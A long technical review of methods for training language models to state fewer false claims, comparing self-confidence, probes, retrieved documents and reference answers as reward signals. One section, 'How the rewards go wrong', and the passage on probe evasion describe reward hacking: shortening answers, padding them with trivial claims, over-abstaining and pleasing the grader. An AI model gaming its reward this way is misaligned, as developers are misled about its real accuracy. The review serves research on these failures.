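When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reviewed their answers without an answer key, their final answers were worse than their first ones. Training on a model's own judgements could still work with a judge too inaccurate for reviewing single answers, because the model learns from thousands of verdicts and can improve if they are right often enough. In the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues, a checker that let through half of the wrong answers was good enough. But a model's misjudgements aren't random, so training may reinforce a misconception that the model judges to be correct every time.

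Most of the methods follow similar steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A language model splits the answers into atomic claims.
3. Some signal scores each claim. It may be the agreement between repeated answers, the model's P(True) or a probe on its activations.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the best claims, trains it to prefer the better answer in each pair, or uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

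### What a rise in precision can mean

Researchers usually report the result as factual precision, but very different changes can produce the same precision. For example, a model's biographies might contain an average of 20 correct and 10 wrong claims.

| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Leaves out most of its false claims | 20 | 2 | 91% |
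| Writes much less | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| States more facts | 30 | 3 | 91% |

A model can also raise its precision by declining to write about people it knows little about. To tell these cases apart, we need the number of correct claims per request, which is roughly

(1 − a) × n × p,

where a is the share of requests on which the model abstains, n is the number of claims in the answers it does give, and p is their precision. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the number of wrong claims. If the number of correct claims rises, the model may simply be stating facts that it had already stored but used to leave out.

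### Confidence compared with Wikipedia

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) made the first clear comparison between a model's confidence and a reference text as training signals. They used GPT-3.5 to extract claims from ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.

In the reference-based version, FactTune-FS, FActScore checked the claims against Wikipedia. In the confidence-based version, FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In both versions, a response's score was the average over its claims, and DPO trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs,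 so biographies of 288 people gave up to 12,960 comparisons without any human checking.

The confidence score measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether the biography gives the model's most common answer. If Llama answers 1955 in 70% of its attempts and 1953 in the rest, the claim scores 0.7 even if the biography gives 1953. Training therefore mainly encourages the model to write about subjects on which its answers are consistent. A variant, FactTune-EC, sums the squared share of each answer (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so its score also doesn't depend on which answer the biography gives.

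The table gives results for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The first row shows the model after it was trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's assistant version of Llama-2.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Error rate | Medical: correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 31% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 37% |
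| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 23% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 38% |
| FactTune-FS (Wikipedia) | 19.3 | 2.8 | 12% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 19% |
| FactTune-MC (confidence) | 11.7 | 3.5 | 22% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 29% |
| FactTune-EC (confidence) | 12.7 | 3.7 | 20% | 12.8 | 5.2 | 29% |

According to the paper's abstract, error rates fell by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat. Those figures are for the version that used Wikipedia, although the paper's detailed results give 47% for biographies. Compared with the same baseline, FactTune-MC reduced the error rate by only about 4% on biographies and 23% on medical questions.

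Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, training on the confidence signal nearly halved the number of wrong claims in biographies, but it also reduced the number of correct claims by about 13%. On medical questions, the model made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, probably because it used more of each paragraph for facts it could recall.

Precision, the share of claims that are correct, isn't enough to judge these methods. In biographies written by the first-generation Llama, precision was nearly the same after training on the model's own confidence (FactTune-MC, 81.9%) as after training with Wikipedia as a reference (FactTune-FS, 81.2%). But the number of correct claims per biography fell from 13.5 to 9.7 with FactTune-MC and rose to 14.5 with FactTune-FS.

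Tian and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, where training on confidence scores helped less. The number of wrong claims fell from 6.3 to 5.0 in biographies but rose from 6.7 to 7.2 on medical questions, where the number of correct claims also rose. All the confidence scores came from the first Llama, so the Llama-2 models were trained on an older model's confidence. Scores from the Llama-2 models themselves might have worked better.

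### Training on what a probe accepts

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, used a probe instead of repeated answers. They had Mistral-7B write ten biographies of each of 7,207 people and split the biographies into claims. One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck, a small checking model, judged to be supported by the person's Wikipedia page. The other kept the claims that a probe on Mistral's activations classified as true. Another model combined the remaining claims into a new biography, and if none remained, the training answer was a refusal. For comparison, they also trained Mistral on the opening sections of the Wikipedia pages.

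They tested the models on 932 other people, again using MiniCheck and Wikipedia. The last two columns show claims per biography written, excluding refusals, and are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Training text | Precision | Claims | Abstained | Correct claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.7 | 44.4 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
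| Wikipedia, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Own, filtered at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Own, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Own, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 8.0 | 2.5 |

Mistral's own text was better training material than Wikipedia. The probe also worked better than the document filter, even though the document filter produced more accurate text and used the same checker as the final test. These results agree with the experiments on unfamiliar facts. The probe probably removed some of the claims that Mistral hadn't learned, which would explain why it improved the Wikipedia text too.

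The rise from 29.6% to 76.6% looks much less impressive once we count claims. The best model's biographies were a sixth as long, with about 8 correct claims instead of 19. If we include the requests on which it abstained, correct claims per request fell by roughly 70%, from about 18.5 to 5.7, and unsupported claims fell by 96%, from about 44 to 1.7.

The untrained model is better only if an unsupported claim does less than about 0.3 times as much harm as a correct claim does good. For most uses of a biography, the trained model would be better, but someone looking for leads to check might prefer the untrained model's longer text.

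To control for length, the researchers kept the same number of claims from each training example in every condition. That number was the smallest left by any of the main filters. They also trained a model on randomly chosen claims, and its precision was 53.4%, so about half of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on judging individual claims. The other half reflects better selection, because the probe-trained model wrote shorter biographies with more correct claims than the randomly filtered model did.

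The random condition still involved some judgement, though. The randomly filtered model abstained on 28.5% of requests, probably because it inherited the lengths set by the other filters. If one of them had rejected every claim about a person, the matched length was zero, so the random filter kept no claims either. The model could then still learn from the filters which people to avoid writing about.

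Some of the probe's advantage over the document filter may come from favouring vague claims. Newman and colleagues examined about 100 claims on which the filters disagreed and found that those accepted only by the probe tended to be less detailed. "She was a chemist" and "she won a state prize in 1958" each count as one claim, but the first is less likely to be wrong and less informative. A model that learns to prefer such claims gains precision without giving shorter answers, and counting claims doesn't detect the loss of detail.

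### Where the documents came in

The best model in this experiment learned from its own text and activations, but its training also relied on outside documents. The probe was fitted using claims about 250 other people, which MiniCheck had labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia. Documents also helped set the matched lengths.

Pages for only 250 people were still enough to fit a probe that could filter text about 7,207 people. This works because the labels teach the probe what Mistral's activations look like when a claim is true, rather than the facts themselves.

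The results varied across models and subjects. The probe outperformed the document filter by about 8 points for Mistral on medical terms, but by practically nothing for Llama-2 on the plots of books and films. After this training, a third model, Gemma, abstained on about half of the requests for biographies.

Mistral's plot summaries were an exception to the loss of content. Before training, they contained ten claims on average, of which only 13.6% were supported. Afterwards, they contained 7.7, of which 70.9% were supported, so the number of correct claims per summary written rose from about 1.4 to 5.5. Even counting the 32% of requests on which it abstained, Mistral gave more correct information than before. Self-filtering can therefore add correct claims as well as remove unsupported ones when a model initially expresses its knowledge badly.

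Training also carried over between subjects. When trained on plots, Mistral reached 68.6% precision on biographies but abstained on 44.5% of them. When trained on medical terms instead, it reached 56.8% precision on biographies and abstained on 3.1%. A developer might not need documents for every subject.

Newman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce useful answers about subjects the model has no information about. They also warn that a model may have less information about people of certain genders or races, and so learn to decline requests about them more often.

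### Probes as rewards

A probe takes little compute to run, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, where a grader has to score a very large number of answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on questions that call for long factual answers.

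The system uses four probes. The first finds the factual claims in an answer, and the second estimates whether each one is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system separately prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the rewards.

Before the reinforcement learning started, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with web search, labelled the claims and rewrites that the researchers used to fit the probes. The training therefore relies on information from outside the model. The researchers estimate that using Gemini directly as the grader for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

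The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it doesn't come from a change in how Gemma answers by itself:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model's answers without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text, which affect what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections that repair the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

To get the full reduction, the system has to monitor the answer as Gemma writes it, generate 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and insert the best one. Even without reinforcement learning, Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 30% when the probes monitored its answers and the system inserted corrections.

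The 10% is small, but it's unusually clean evidence. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Those answers kept corrections outside the text. When the system inserted corrections into the text instead, the number of claims fell to 59.1 per answer.

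The probes flagged 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemma replaced 22% of the flagged claims with correct ones, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. About one hallucination in eight therefore became a correct statement without Gemma looking anything up at the time. Like the scientist questions in TrapQA, these cases suggest that a model can fail to use a fact it has learned. Prompting Gemma to grade its candidate corrections worked much less well than scoring them with the probes. With 256 candidates, selection by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

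A model trained this way might learn to produce activations that score well on the probe instead of better answers. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, so the trained model could influence the score only through what it wrote. They saw no sign of evasion, but they accept that longer training could change this. Another weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the results would not reveal an error that Gemini makes consistently. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also explores internal signals as a training reward, in a system with retrieval.

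### Labelling doubtful reasoning

Models that reason before answering can also filter out doubtful claims before stating them. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration-aware generation, in which the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then bases its answer on the reliable steps. A doubtful date, for example, can appear in the reasoning and be left out of the answer.

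To label the training data, the researchers split each reasoning step into claims, searched the web for evidence and marked the step as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to remove what depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The model learned from about 5,000 such examples and then had to estimate reliability without searching.

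The researchers scored the models with VeriScore, which here combines precision with coverage, as SAFE does. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5 to 73.1 and Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8. Reinforcement learning with Binary RAR, a reward based on retrieved documents, brought them to 68.5 and 68.1. A method that taught the model to abstain on whole questions scored only 44.2 for Qwen and 24.2 for Llama, because a model that declines a long question leaves out everything it does know about it.

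The labels influence the answers. Randomly switching unreliable labels to reliable made the answers longer, and randomly switching reliable labels to unreliable made them shorter. Without labels in the reasoning, Qwen3-14B's score on biographies fell from 54.7 to 48.1, so the improvement wasn't due only to imitating GPT-5's cleaned-up answers.

It's harder to say how much correct content the method preserves. Answers from the Qwen3 models were 56% to 63% shorter. The coverage part of the score counts supported claims only up to K, which the researchers set to the median number across all the models' answers. With K = 20, an answer that goes from 40 supported claims to 20 loses half of its correct content, but its coverage score stays the same. The combined score shows that the answers still contained a reasonable amount of information, but not how much correct content they lost.

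### Rewarding the model for including what it knows

To keep the model from simply writing less, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for covering a checklist of facts that the model has shown it can state.

Before training, the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, answers each question eight times. A separate model extracts the claims, and a verifier compares them with Wikipedia. After some pruning, the supported claims become the checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also train a small reward model to estimate, without looking anything up, whether a claim is true.

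During reinforcement learning, half of the factual reward is the average truthfulness score of the answer's claims. A quarter is the share of all checklist facts that the answer states correctly, and the last quarter is the share it gets right of the checklist facts it addresses. For example, an answer that states eight of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts one and omits one, with an average truthfulness of 0.8, gets 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.22 = 0.82. A short answer that states only two of the ten facts, both correctly, with an average truthfulness of 0.9, gets 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.75, even though it would score higher than the first answer on truthfulness alone.

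The table compares several training signals on two benchmarks of long factual answers. Coverage is measured against 64 claims on LongFact and 32 on LongWiki.

| Training signal | LongFact precision | LongFact coverage | LongWiki precision | LongWiki coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.5% | 61.4% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| The model's own P(True) | 71.8% | 23.2% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| FActScore | 69.0% | 63.4% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
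| Truthfulness reward only | 79.3% | 63.3% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist rewards only | 67.2% | 72.9% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Full method | 70.4% | 77.6% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The P(True) baseline comes closest to a closed loop, and its results are poor. On LongFact, precision rose by about three points while coverage fell from the equivalent of 39 supported claims to 15. Another baseline, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident. It hardly changed the scores of a distilled version of Qwen on the same benchmark, where precision rose from 76.0% to 77.4% and coverage fell from 40.3% to 39.7%.

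The full method improved both precision and coverage. It also worked on the finished assistant version of Qwen, which doesn't reason before it answers, raising coverage on LongFact from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. The gains therefore didn't come only from teaching a base model to reason first, and the assistant had been leaving out a great deal that it could have stated correctly.

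Li and colleagues' description of the rewards as free of external knowledge is true only of the reinforcement learning stage, because they used Wikipedia to choose which claims went on the checklist and which ones the reward model learned to treat as true. The facts came from the base model, though. The researchers say the method is not meant to teach new facts and could reinforce the base model's mistakes, a risk they try to limit by checking against Wikipedia.

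### Judging with the documents at hand

The last of these methods is RLFH, from *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). The model judges every claim itself, but with documents to read. It first answers a question and splits the answer into claims. For each claim, it receives passages from Wikipedia and decides whether the claim is correct, wrong or too uncertain to tell, and whether it hedged the claim in its answer. It also rates how informative the claim is from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim applies at the point in the answer where the claim ends, so training can discourage one false sentence without discouraging the rest.

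The judge changes along with the model because they are the same network. The table compares this arrangement with fixed judges, using results for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies, which weren't part of its training.

| Judge during training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 52.0% | 5.7 | 2.6 | 97% |
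| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 6.8 | 2.8 | 96% |
| Frozen copy of Llama | 57.5% | 15.1 | 8.9 | 83% |
| The model itself | 55.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |

Llama got a higher FActScore when trained on Qwen's judgements than on its own, but its biographies lost more than 60% of their correct claims, compared with almost none when it was trained on its own judgements. On the type of question it had trained on, the self-judged model answered every question, with more correct claims than before (6.2 instead of 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones. This is good evidence that, at least for that type of question, it didn't improve merely by leaving claims out.

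Qwen2.5-7B lost more useful output when it judged itself. Wrong claims in its biographies fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct claims also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered dropped from 73% to 59%. Using a frozen copy of Qwen as the judge gave the same average FActScore across the three tests as using one that was updated during training, so updating the judge doesn't always help.

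Wen and colleagues warn that a model which checks itself without human oversight might both make errors and approve them. The Wikipedia passages reduce this danger because the model has to compare its claim with a text it didn't write. But if the model misreads a passage as supporting its mistake, the reward makes the mistake more likely.

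## What changes when the grading model checks answers against documents?

When Llama graded its own claims against Wikipedia passages, much of the information about what was true came from Wikipedia rather than from the model. Other researchers have also had a model grade claims against documents, but they used a separate, fixed model as the grader.

The documents are the outside signal S in the data-processing inequality, and the grader passes a little of S to the model during training. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, while identifying a birthday takes 8.5 bits. A model needs far fewer verdicts to learn that its guesses about obscure people tend to fail than to learn their birthdays, so this feedback should teach a model caution more easily than it teaches facts.

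FactTune's Wikipedia-based version ranked a fixed set of answers before training began. Most newer methods use online reinforcement learning, in which the grader scores new answers from the model throughout training, so the feedback addresses the model's current errors.

### How Binary RAR grades an answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which passes or fails each answer as a whole. They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two fully trained open models that reason before they answer.

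The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers kept prompts whose replies contained checkable facts, searched Google using each prompt's reference reply, and saved up to ten web pages per prompt. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, a keyword search selects eight passages from the saved pages.
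3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the grader finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Reading the answer in one pass, without splitting it into claims, made the system two to four times faster than claim-by-claim checking.

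The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), calculates an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a prompt asks for a chemist's birthday, and the saved pages include the date. One of the eight answers has the right date, five have wrong dates and two are "I don't know". Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 to the right answer and both "I don't know" answers, and 0 to the rest, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

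| Answer | Number | Right-or-wrong grading | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Wrong date | 5 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

Binary RAR gives an abstention the same score as the right date, whereas ordinary grading gives it the same score as a wrong one. The worry is that a model that always abstained would get full marks, because it would never contradict a document.

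A penalty for drifting away from the original model works against this. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original proportions. If the original model gets a question right 30% of the time, gets it wrong 60% of the time and otherwise abstains, the ideal model would answer correctly 75% of the time and abstain 25% of the time. Real training only approximates this, and on new questions the model has to rely on its own uncertainty to tell which answers would fail.

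### Fewer errors without new facts

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The biography and WildHallucinations columns show the percentage of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support. PopQA asks short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. For both, the table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the model was free to abstain. AlpacaEval gives the model general instructions and measures how often a GPT-4.1 judge prefers its replies, adjusted for length, so higher is better.

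| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Supervised, on its most accurate answers | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| DPO, more accurate answers preferred | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
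| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6% on average across the two short-answer tests. Across the two long-answer tests, it cut unsupported claims from an average of 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the 39.3% relative reduction in the paper's abstract. The introduction's figures for long answers, a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, cover only biographies. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are percentage-point drops on PopQA and GPQA, equivalent to relative drops of 62% and 43%.

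Most of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while wrong answers fell by 44 points. When told to answer every question, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so its knowledge had changed little.

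An accuracy of 40% on attempted questions is still low. Under the threshold rule with t = 0.5, the trained model would score about −9 on PopQA, far better than the original's −51 but below the zero it would get by always abstaining.

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a much better tradeoff than with Newman and colleagues' probe filter, which removed more than half of the correct claims along with the unsupported ones.

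Binary RAR also had small side effects. It lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% for the continuous reward, which Chen, Asai and colleagues calculated with VeriScore as the share of supported claims. With the continuous reward, the model tended to write general statements that were safely true, or correct facts that nobody had asked for. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with the continuous reward and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

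The researchers stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval, so the stopping rule helped limit the damage. Training with the continuous reward still harmed general ability, even though they stopped it after about 1,000 steps, half the usual number.

### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe an answer as correct if the evidence supports all of it, but their grader applies a looser rule. They instruct it to give a score of 1 even if an answer includes information missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts them. If a model invents a state prize for the chemist and the retrieved passages contain nothing about prizes, the answer can still score 1.

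The looser rule works better when retrieval fails. If all the passages are irrelevant, every answer in the group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A grader that required support would instead penalise true claims because the search had missed the evidence for them.

Learning from contradictions also seems to have led the model to make fewer unsupported claims of other kinds. Binary RAR did best on the long-answer tests, where any claim without support counted as an error.

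### Adding a reward for relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) kept the claim-by-claim score but tried to stop models from exploiting it. An early version of the paper's model gave an accurate and detailed but mostly irrelevant answer when asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

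They used online reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web searches support. The original model also writes an answer, and R is 1 if it rates the new answer above its own and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision. The extra 1 in its denominator lowers the score of very short answers, so an answer with a single supported claim scores 0.50, while one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance.

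Llama 4 wrote the synthetic training prompts to resemble real users' factual questions. Checking many claims at once cut the time to grade an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, which made it practical to grade answers during training.

The table gives averages over six tests of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

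| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

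The model trained for precision and detail made 63% more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Counting correct claims can identify a model that simply writes less, but not one that changes the subject.

The paper's main results use a model trained with λ set to zero, so the reward covered only precision and relevance. This model still produced 23% more supported claims than the original model. It answered without access to documents, so the additional claims probably came from information it had learned in earlier training.

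The researchers did not have people check the results because of the cost, which Min and colleagues had estimated at about $4 per answer in 2023. But they used different grading models for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one grader's preferences.

These results may also help explain the 22.8% fall on AlpacaEval. The continuous reward in the Binary RAR experiment apparently had no relevance term, so it resembles the precision-only reward here. Binary RAR outperformed that continuous reward, but the two papers used different models and tests, so their results don't show whether it would also outperform a continuous reward that includes relevance.

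### Rewards based on reference answers

For short questions, a grader can compare the response with a known answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the grader and gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This applies the threshold rule, with t = 0.5, in training. The table shows the advantages for the chemist question above and for an easier question that the model usually gets right.

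| Answer | Hard question: 1 right, 2 abstain, 5 wrong | Easier question: 6 right, 1 abstains, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.12 | +0.54 |
| "I don't know" | +0.71 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −0.71 | −2.33 |

The same reward encourages abstention on the hard question but discourages it on the easier one. Binary RAR would encourage abstention on both and rely on the drift penalty to preserve correct answers.

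Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG's test questions:

| Training | Documents in prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | No | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
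| TruthRL | No | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| None | Yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | Yes | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

In closed-book answering, TruthRL removed nearly two thirds of the errors but slightly reduced the number of right answers, so the model learned when to abstain rather than learning more answers. With documents in the prompt, errors fell and right answers increased, probably because the model got better at finding them in the text. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers did the most harm in closed-book answering, as expected from the experiments on unfamiliar facts.

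The model did not need a separate estimate of what it knew. In one variant, the researchers identified questions that the original model got wrong in all 256 attempts and gave a full reward for abstaining on them. With three reward levels, this made the overall score slightly worse. They suggest the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model changed.

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a, a model with probability p of being right should answer when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 25% when a is −0.5 and 75% when a is 0.5. In the experiment with documents, as a rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

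Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they measure success by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so an abstention also counts as zero in their measure. If an abstention counts for half as much as a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores 51.6 and the one trained with zero scores 49.2.

### How the rewards go wrong

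Models can raise their scores without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The simplest way is to write shorter answers. If each of a model's claims has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of being free of errors, and an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance. When only error-free answers are rewarded, a model can therefore score higher by writing less, even if its knowledge doesn't change.

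Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the drift penalty was weak (β = 0.001), the model wrote short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value probably varies between models and a developer has to find it by testing.

With all-or-nothing rewards, a model can also fail to learn anything from long answers. In the 30-claim example, all eight answers contain an error about 71% of the time. They then all get a reward of 0, so the rewards don't show which answer was better. *MARCH* (2026) describes a similarly strict "zero-tolerance" reward, which penalises the entire response if any of its claims doesn't match a document-based check.

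Partial credit would provide a signal in such cases, but the model can exploit it in other ways. When the Qwen3-32B grader rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the grader scored higher. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, the model learned to add correct but less relevant statements.

Grader errors can distort training even when the reward is well designed. In one test, Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model grader with a simple rule-based one. The trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, but judging by its net score, it got almost none right and abstained on the other 96%. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of how they were worded, which would make abstaining the safest choice.

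A grader that is poor at detecting factual errors can increase them. The general-quality reward in the Binary RAR experiment raised the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In an example from that experiment, correcting a factual error improved an answer's quality score by only 0.1.

Subjects that the documents don't cover are harder to deal with. Binary RAR drops prompts with fewer than three usable pages, so its training data leave out many of the obscure subjects on which models are most likely to invent facts. The caution it teaches carries over to some extent, because errors also fell on WildHallucinations, which emphasises rare subjects. But the researchers could score those answers only where they had documents. If no available source describes a person, neither the training nor the test would detect an invented date in an answer about them.

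### What developers disclose

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model, describes factuality training in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, a small model distilled from GPT-5 splits each answer into claims. A second system searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources, then labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The reward penalises uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones, so it is stricter than Binary RAR and can penalise a true claim that the search fails to confirm.

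One training step can produce thousands of claims, so Baichuan stores verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. This cut searches by about 85%, but the company acknowledges that this method can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage, a serious error in medicine. Baichuan uses a later noise-reduction step to address this, but that step also groups claims by similarity.

Baichuan identifies two ways a model can exploit a penalty on the share of wrong claims. It can pad the answer, since adding ten trivial true claims to an answer with two errors in ten claims halves the error rate from 20% to 10%. It can also become too cautious and say less.

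To discourage padding, Baichuan merges similar claims and weights each one by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer. Merging should stop a model from repeating a fact in different words. The weighting may not do much against new but trivial claims, because each one closely matches its own sentence. To prevent excessive caution, Baichuan ties the size of the penalty to a separate score for medical quality. The penalty is almost zero for scores below 0.75, reaches half strength at 0.85 and is close to full strength above 0.95.

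With this training, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a general test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. Baichuan measured the claim rates with a more careful version of the checking system used in training, so mistakes common to both versions would not show up in the results.

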